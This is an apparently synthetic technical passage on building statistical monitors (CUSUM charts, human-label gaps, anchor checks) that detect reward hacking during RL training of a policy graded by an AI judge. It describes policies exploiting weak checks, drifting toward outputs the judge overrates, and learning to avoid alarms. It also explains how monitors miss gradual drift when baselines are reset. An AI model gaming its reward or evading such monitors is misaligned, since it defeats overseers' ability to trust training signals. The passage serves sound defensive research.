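Recorded runs, such as the 325 from Deng and colleagues' *SimHack*, can also supply the prior probabilities that Shiryaev's rule requires, because they show when hacking began. With the constant probability of 1 percent per step used earlier, the rule would give a 95 percent probability that hacking had begun after 300 steps, even if the scores or labels contained no evidence either way. A prior based on recorded onset dates avoids this problem.

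Suppose a quarter of earlier runs with a given recipe never hacked, and the onsets in the rest were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of step 100 and a standard deviation of 30 steps. For a run that has not hacked yet, the probability of onset at the next step is then about 0.3 percent at step 50, 1.6 percent at step 100 and 0.5 percent at step 160. The prior alone cannot raise the probability of hacking above 75 percent, so reaching a threshold of 95 percent requires supporting evidence.

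That evidence should come from the labelled gap. The schedule can also help in planning where to concentrate labels, for example between steps 50 and 150, where about 90 percent of the expected onsets lie.

The definition of onset has to match the one the monitor uses. The *SimHack* threshold, half of all outputs, is late for an early warning. In the HealthBench run with certain words, the feature rose from 20 to about 50 percent of high-scoring outputs in roughly 14 steps, so the two definitions would place onset at similar steps. In the VerInstruct run with the fixed structure, a rise of just ten percentage points took 140 steps, so the two onsets could be far apart.

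A prior on the onset step also loses its value when the exploit changes. The *SimHack* runs used coding problems, so their onset steps wouldn't carry over to a judge that grades medical advice. Even within CHERRL, changing only the rewarded feature on HealthBench moved the onset from step 68 to step 460. An engineer who doesn't know which flaw the policy will exploit should spread the prior over the whole run and keep labelling throughout.

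## Setting up and maintaining a monitor for one training run

Labelling outputs takes people's time at every step of a run, so the engineer has to decide before training how small a change the monitor should catch. The example in this section is a 300-step run in which people label 20 outputs per step, each from a different prompt. The judge-human gap for a single output has a standard deviation of 0.25.

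### The change to detect and the stream that shows it

A threshold needs a more specific target than "reward hacking," such as an average gap on fresh outputs at least 0.056 higher than the starting policy's. The right increase depends on how much false progress the engineer can accept. For example, if the mean score has risen by 0.10 and the gap by 0.056, more than half of the apparent improvement is judge error.

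The target determines which stream to monitor. The table shows how four streams respond to the three causes of a changing score, assuming the mix of prompts is stable.

| Stream | Policy improves | Judge changes | Policy moves to overrated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Rise | Rise or fall | Rise |
| Anchor gap | Flat | Moves, if the change affects outputs like the anchors | Flat |
| Fresh-output gap | Usually flat, may fall | Moves | Rises |
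| Share of good outputs at a given score | Flat or rises | Moves | Falls at some scores |

No single row separates all three causes, but the two gaps together usually do. The last row suits pass/fail judges, whose labels fall into only two groups. With a finer scale, it needs enough labels at each score level. The example therefore uses the fresh gap as the main stream and the anchor gap as a check on the judge. It uses raw scores, which are easy to collect, only as a sign that more outputs may need labeling.

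### Measuring noise on a frozen checkpoint

A training run has no period in which nothing changes, but an engineer can create one by freezing the starting checkpoint and having it answer 40 batches of training prompts. People label 20 outputs from each batch. Feng and colleagues have to assume that the earliest part of their monitored data is free of drift, but with a frozen checkpoint, the policy can't drift during the baseline period.

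The 800 labels give the gap's standard deviation and its baseline mean, the latter with a standard error of 0.009. Scoring the same outputs several times shows how much of the variation is scoring noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, it contributes 0.01 to the gap's variance of 0.0625, so averaging repeated scorings could reduce the number of labels needed by at most 16 percent.

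The average of 20 gaps has a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.056$. This is the unit for the chart, so the target rise is one unit.

### Choosing the test and its threshold

A one-sided CUSUM fits this target because the engineer has named a shift size and averages of 20 gaps are roughly normal. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the usual rule of setting $k$ to half the target shift, so $k = 0.5$ here. With $h = 5$, the chart subtracts 0.028 from each step's excess gap and raises an alarm when the accumulated excess passes 0.28.

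Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of 10.3 steps, or about 207 labels, and an average run length of 938 steps. A table from the software company SAS, calculated by a more exact method, gives 10.38 and 931 steps.

A rise half as large takes about 31 steps, or 610 labels, to detect after retuning to $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8.46$, compared with 38 steps, or 760 labels, on the original chart. The SAS table has no row for $h = 8.46$, but it lists 28.8 steps for $h = 8$ and 36.7 for $h = 10$. Published tables can also contain errors. For $k = 0.25$ and $h = 6$, the one-sided table lists an average run length of 350.80, while the two-sided table implies 250.80, which agrees with Siegmund's formula. *Package 'spc'* (Knoth, 2024) documents an R package that avoids interpolation by finding the threshold for a chosen average run length. The package also calculates run lengths under gradual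 drift.

The next table shows how the label budget affects both delays. Each chart is tuned to the rise in its column and has an average run length of 938 steps.

| Labels per step | Standard error | Delay for a rise of 0.056 | Delay for a rise of 0.028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.112 | 31 steps (153 labels) | 82 steps (408 labels) |
| 10 | 0.079 | 18 steps (180 labels) | 51 steps (507 labels) |
| 20 | 0.056 | 10 steps (207 labels) | 31 steps (611 labels) |
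| 40 | 0.040 | 6 steps (234 labels) | 18 steps (718 labels) |

If you label fewer outputs per step, you use fewer labels before the alarm, but the policy trains longer on a faulty reward. Averages of only five gaps may also be far from normally distributed, so the first row is the least reliable.

An average run length of 938 steps is too short for a 300-step training run, because the chance of a false alarm during the run would be 27 percent. Raising $h$ to about 6.8 reduces that chance to 5 percent and increases the delay in detecting the target rise to 14 steps, or 280 labels. A betting test that starts a new bettor at every step, each with a stake of 1/300, would take about 17 steps at best with the same 5 percent limit. Its guarantee doesn't require normally distributed data, so the three extra steps may be worth it.

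Error in the baseline matters more than the choice between these tests. If the baseline estimate is one standard error too low, the CUSUM's false-alarm probability rises from 5 to about 26 percent. Adding one standard error to the baseline protects against this, but it increases the detection delay from 14 steps to 19 if the original estimate was correct.

### When hacking spreads faster than labels arrive

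The gap in the fast exploit that Wang and colleagues recorded was estimated earlier to rise by about 0.011 per step for 18 steps. Without noise, the chart with 20 labels per step and $h = 6.8$ raises an alarm after about 11 steps, when the gap has grown by 0.12. A chart retuned for five labels per step takes about 18 steps, which is as long as the entire rise. If labels arrive 10 steps late, even the chart with 20 labels per step raises its alarm only after the rise has ended.

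The engineer can pause training and label a burst of outputs whenever the raw scores jump suddenly. This takes less labelling than adding labels at every step to catch an exploit that may never happen. A chart that compares each step with the previous 20 detects this exploit after about five steps. By then the gap has risen by 0.055, or 2.8 standard errors if people label 200 outputs at once. Honest learning will also trigger some of these bursts. Each one uses 200 labels and delays training, but none leads the engineer to discard a healthy policy.

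### One chart or several

When people label each output on five criteria, the engineer can monitor five gaps or their average. Monitoring five gaps on separate charts creates more chances of a false alarm, so keeping the combined average run length at 938 steps requires each chart to have an average run length of about 4,690 steps. This raises $h$ from 5 to 6.6 and the delay in detecting a one-unit rise from 10.3 to 13.5 steps.

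Pooling can delay detection much more. If only one of the five criteria's gaps rises by 0.056, the average rises by 0.011. A pooled chart tuned to that rise takes about 36 steps to detect it, assuming errors are independent across criteria. If all five gaps rise by 0.056, the pooled chart needs only about three steps, though real errors are usually correlated, which reduces this advantage. An engineer who doesn't know what form hacking will take can add the pooled chart to the five individual charts and adjust the thresholds again.

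Unlike splitting by criterion, splitting by topic leaves fewer labels for each chart. With five equally common topics, each gets four labels per step, and detecting a rise of 0.056 in one topic takes about 52 steps. The pooled chart would take about 109 steps to detect the same rise, so splitting still helps, but both charts are slow. Li doesn't split the anchor test by topic, reasoning that a judge change probably affects all topics. The test therefore has less power to detect a change that affects only some outputs, such as those with a lot of code.

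### Rehearsing on recorded runs

Before relying on the monitor, the engineer should replay it on earlier runs that used the same recipe and that human labels showed to be healthy. The false-alarm rate in these replays may differ from the calculated one because real gaps are not exactly normal or fully independent. Zero alarms in 60 independent replays would put the rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Replays that reuse the same few runs give weaker evidence.

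The engineer then injects a change at a random step and measures how long the chart takes to detect it. Early hacking affects only some outputs, so adding a constant to every judge score would be unrealistic. Adding 0.5 to a random 11 percent of the scores raises the average gap by about 0.056 and its standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.30. Increasing that share from step to step in the replay also tests how well the chart detects gradual hacking.

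To see how a policy responds to the reward, which an injected change can't show, the engineer can train a short side run with a planted bonus, as Wang and colleagues did. The engineer can then run the monitor on it without telling the labellers which feature earns the bonus.

Another source would be the 325 coding runs that Deng and colleagues recorded and plan to release. In those runs, code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing either the held-out tests or a weaker check that the policy could exploit. An engineer could draw 20 outputs from each step and use the held-out test results in place of human labels. The dataset's own "hack" label can't replace those results because, in one of the two environments, it also covers code that passes the held-out tests but includes a weak test function of its own. Such code shows an attempt to cheat, but its reward is correct. For runs that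 never reach their threshold, Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last step. A replay should keep those runs as they are and not automatically treat them as healthy controls, because a run that never becomes mostly hacked may still contain some hacking.

### The response to an alarm

The engineer should write down how to respond to an alarm before the first training step, because a rising score makes it tempting to explain an alarm away. In the example, an alarm pauses training. The engineer saves the checkpoint, has the judge rescore all the anchors at once, and asks people to label 200 new outputs from the current policy. The labels that triggered the alarm can't confirm it, because a chance run of unusually high gaps may have caused it.

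The new labels confirm the alarm if their average gap is more than 0.033 above the baseline. This happens about 5 percent of the time if the gap has not risen and 88 percent of the time if it has risen by 0.056. The 5 percent figure will be somewhat higher after a false alarm, because a baseline estimate that is too low makes both the alarm and the confirmation more likely.

While people label, the engineer can look for the cause, starting with the training log. A change in the prompt mix, sampling temperature, group of labellers or scoring prompt may explain the timing. The engineer can then check the anchors. If the anchor gap has moved, Li treats the main alarm as unreliable until the engineer has established a new reference for the judge.

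If the anchors haven't moved, the engineer should compare high-scoring outputs from early and late in the run, then check any suspected feature with the counts and edits described earlier. Wang and colleagues' agent drops its alert if none of its explanations passes such checks. A human team shouldn't dismiss a confirmed rise in the gap for that reason, since the policy may be using a trick that nobody has thought of.

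Each finding needs a planned action. If the judge changed, the engineer restores the old version or measures the new one's effect before training continues. If the policy has moved towards overrated outputs, the engineer returns to a checkpoint from before the estimated onset and repairs the judge or the rubric. If the new labels don't confirm the alarm, training resumes with the sum reset to zero and the baseline unchanged. If the engineer feeds alarms back into the reward, the policy learns to avoid triggering them, and they lose their value as evidence.

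After a restart, the engineer may want the chart to react faster in case the repair failed. JMP's *Statistical details for average run length* describes a head start, which means starting the sum above zero. For the chart with $h = 5$, starting at 2.5 cuts the delay in detecting a one-unit rise from about 10 steps to 6 and lowers the average run length only from 938 to about 900.

### Estimating when hacking began

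The CUSUM estimates that a change began at the step after the sum was last zero. This estimate is too late when the change is gradual. If the gap grows by 0.001 per step, it takes 28 steps to reach the allowance of 0.028, and until then the sum does not tend to grow.

An engineer can also calculate a range of steps at which the change may have occurred. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) describes a method that simulates streams with a change at each candidate step, runs the same detector on them, and keeps the steps that are compatible with the recorded data. If the alarm was not false, the range includes the true step with at least the chosen probability. The version for a known baseline distribution assumes independent observations and a single abrupt change, so it is less suitable for hacking that spreads slowly.

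Stored outputs allow a more direct approach. If the onset lies somewhere in a range of 160 steps, people can label 200 outputs from around the middle of the range. The engineer then keeps the earlier half if the gap had already risen by that point, and the later half if it had not. Four rounds use 800 labels and narrow the range to 10 steps, provided that the gap rose steadily and every round's result was correct. If the exploit is a phrase that software can search for, the engineer can count it at every step without any labels. The estimated onset depends on how onset is defined, so a range is better to report than a single step.

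### When to reset the baseline

Setting the sum to zero discards accumulated evidence, but a continuing rise will build it up again. Changing the baseline is riskier because later scores are then compared with the current gap. Suppose the gap grows by 0.001 per step and $h = 5$. If we ignore noise, a fixed baseline triggers the alarm after about 52 steps. If the engineer takes a new baseline every 50 steps, the alarm never comes, and after 300 steps the gap has grown by 0.30.

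Resetting the baseline is legitimate when something other than the policy has changed and the engineer can measure its effect. Suppose the baseline gap was 0.05, the judge's provider replaces the model, and the gap is now 0.15. Using 0.15 as the new baseline would hide any hacking that has already occurred. Instead, the engineer should have the new judge rescore the original baseline outputs, whose labels already exist. If their average score rises by 0.04, the new baseline is 0.09, and the remaining rise of 0.06 is unexplained. The new judge may treat the current policy's outputs differently, so if the old judge is still available, the engineer should also score recent labelled outputs with both.

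The same approach works for a new scoring scale or a new group of labellers, who can relabel some of the baseline outputs. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors too, because the standard that the labels represent may change. An alarm without an identified cause never justifies a new baseline. It is also sensible to keep a second record of the gap that is never reset and is adjusted only by these measured corrections.

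If the judge is retrained during the run, it may adapt to a small shift before the chart can detect it, as a continually retrained model often did in simulations by Feng and colleagues. They describe monitoring and updating as a competition. This adaptation can be a successful repair, since the gap falls when the judge stops overrating an exploit. To verify the repair, the engineer needs to set aside some labels that the judge never trains on, because the gap may otherwise be small only on outputs whose labels the judge has already seen.

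### Signs that the monitor is failing

Constant alarms can mean that the noise estimate is wrong, that the chart is responding to genuine learning, or that a real rise has continued. Running the chart on new outputs from the frozen checkpoint tests the first possibility. If it still raises frequent alarms, the standard deviation or the baseline is wrong. If it doesn't, the spacing of the alarms in the training run helps distinguish a lasting rise from false alarms. With $h = 6.8$, a lasting rise of one unit causes an alarm about every 14 steps after each restart, whereas false alarms should be thousands of steps apart.

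If scores rise for a long time without an alarm, training may be going well, or the monitor may be unable to detect hacking. The engineer can estimate the current gap from the latest 20 steps, which have 400 labels. If that estimate equals the baseline, the true rise is below about 0.025 with 95 percent confidence. This bound is more useful to report than the absence of an alarm, but it relies on the labellers. To test whether the tricks that fool the judge also fool them, the engineer can add some outputs of known quality to their queue, including a few with polished but worthless additions. The engineer should also check that the labelled sample still includes high-scoring outputs and that labels aren't arriving late.

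An alarm that follows a change of prompts suggests the new prompt mix changed the gap. Comparing gaps within each prompt type tests this. But the timing doesn't prove the alarm is harmless. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on easy prompts first may speed up hacking, because correct answers are rarer on the later, harder prompts and so compete less with the exploit. If the gap on hard prompts keeps growing after the switch, the new prompts may have made the policy more likely to exploit the judge.
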